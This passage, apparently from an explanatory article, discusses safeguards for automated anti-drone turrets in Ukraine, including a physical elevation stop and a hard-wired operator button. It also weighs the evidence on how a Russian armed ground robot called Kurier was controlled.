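A software change could let many of these turrets target people, and Bullfrog's footage suggests that in some cases the change would be small. Software locks are hard for outsiders to check, but it helps that drones are usually higher up than people.

Engineers could weld a stop to the mount so that the gun cannot point lower than five degrees above the horizontal. At one kilometre, a line rising at five degrees is 87 metres up. The turret could still use its whole effective range against any drone flying above about 90 metres, but on flat ground its bullets would pass over the heads of people standing anywhere from a few metres away to the limit of that range. An inspector could check the stop with a spirit level. Bullets that missed would still come down a few kilometres away and could hit someone there. The stop would not protect people in tall buildings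 either, since at 500 metres the same line is 44 metres up, level with about the fourteenth floor of a tower block. The turret would also be unable to hit some low-flying drones, and Russia would soon discover this.

That remedy suits Kyiv but not the front line. Small explosive drones often attack soldiers from just above the ground, so a turret that defends a trench must be able to fire almost horizontally. This means it can also hit infantry, including friendly soldiers returning from patrol. The main safeguard for these turrets is the operator's button. A wired button that the software cannot bypass would be much better than an icon on a screen.

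As of early December 2026, nobody had publicly documented a stationary turret in Ukraine firing at infantry by itself. The war has produced mobile machines for firing at infantry. In autumn 2025 Ukrainian drones destroyed a Russian ground robot called Kurier, armed with an automatic grenade launcher, according to the 7th Rapid Response Corps' *Pokrovsk Defenders Destroy Enemy Combat UGV for the First Time* (2025). The corps says Russian troops had moved it by remote control onto flat ground near Ukrainian positions, hoping for a chance to fire.

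The account is good evidence that the robot was there and of what it carried. It is weaker evidence of how the robot worked, because the corps does not explain how it knew that someone was driving it remotely, and driving is a separate function from firing. It is still unclear whether the launcher needed a command for each shot and what it did if the radio link failed. Engineers could answer both questions far better with a captured robot than with a destroyed one, because they could cut the link and see whether the launcher still fires.
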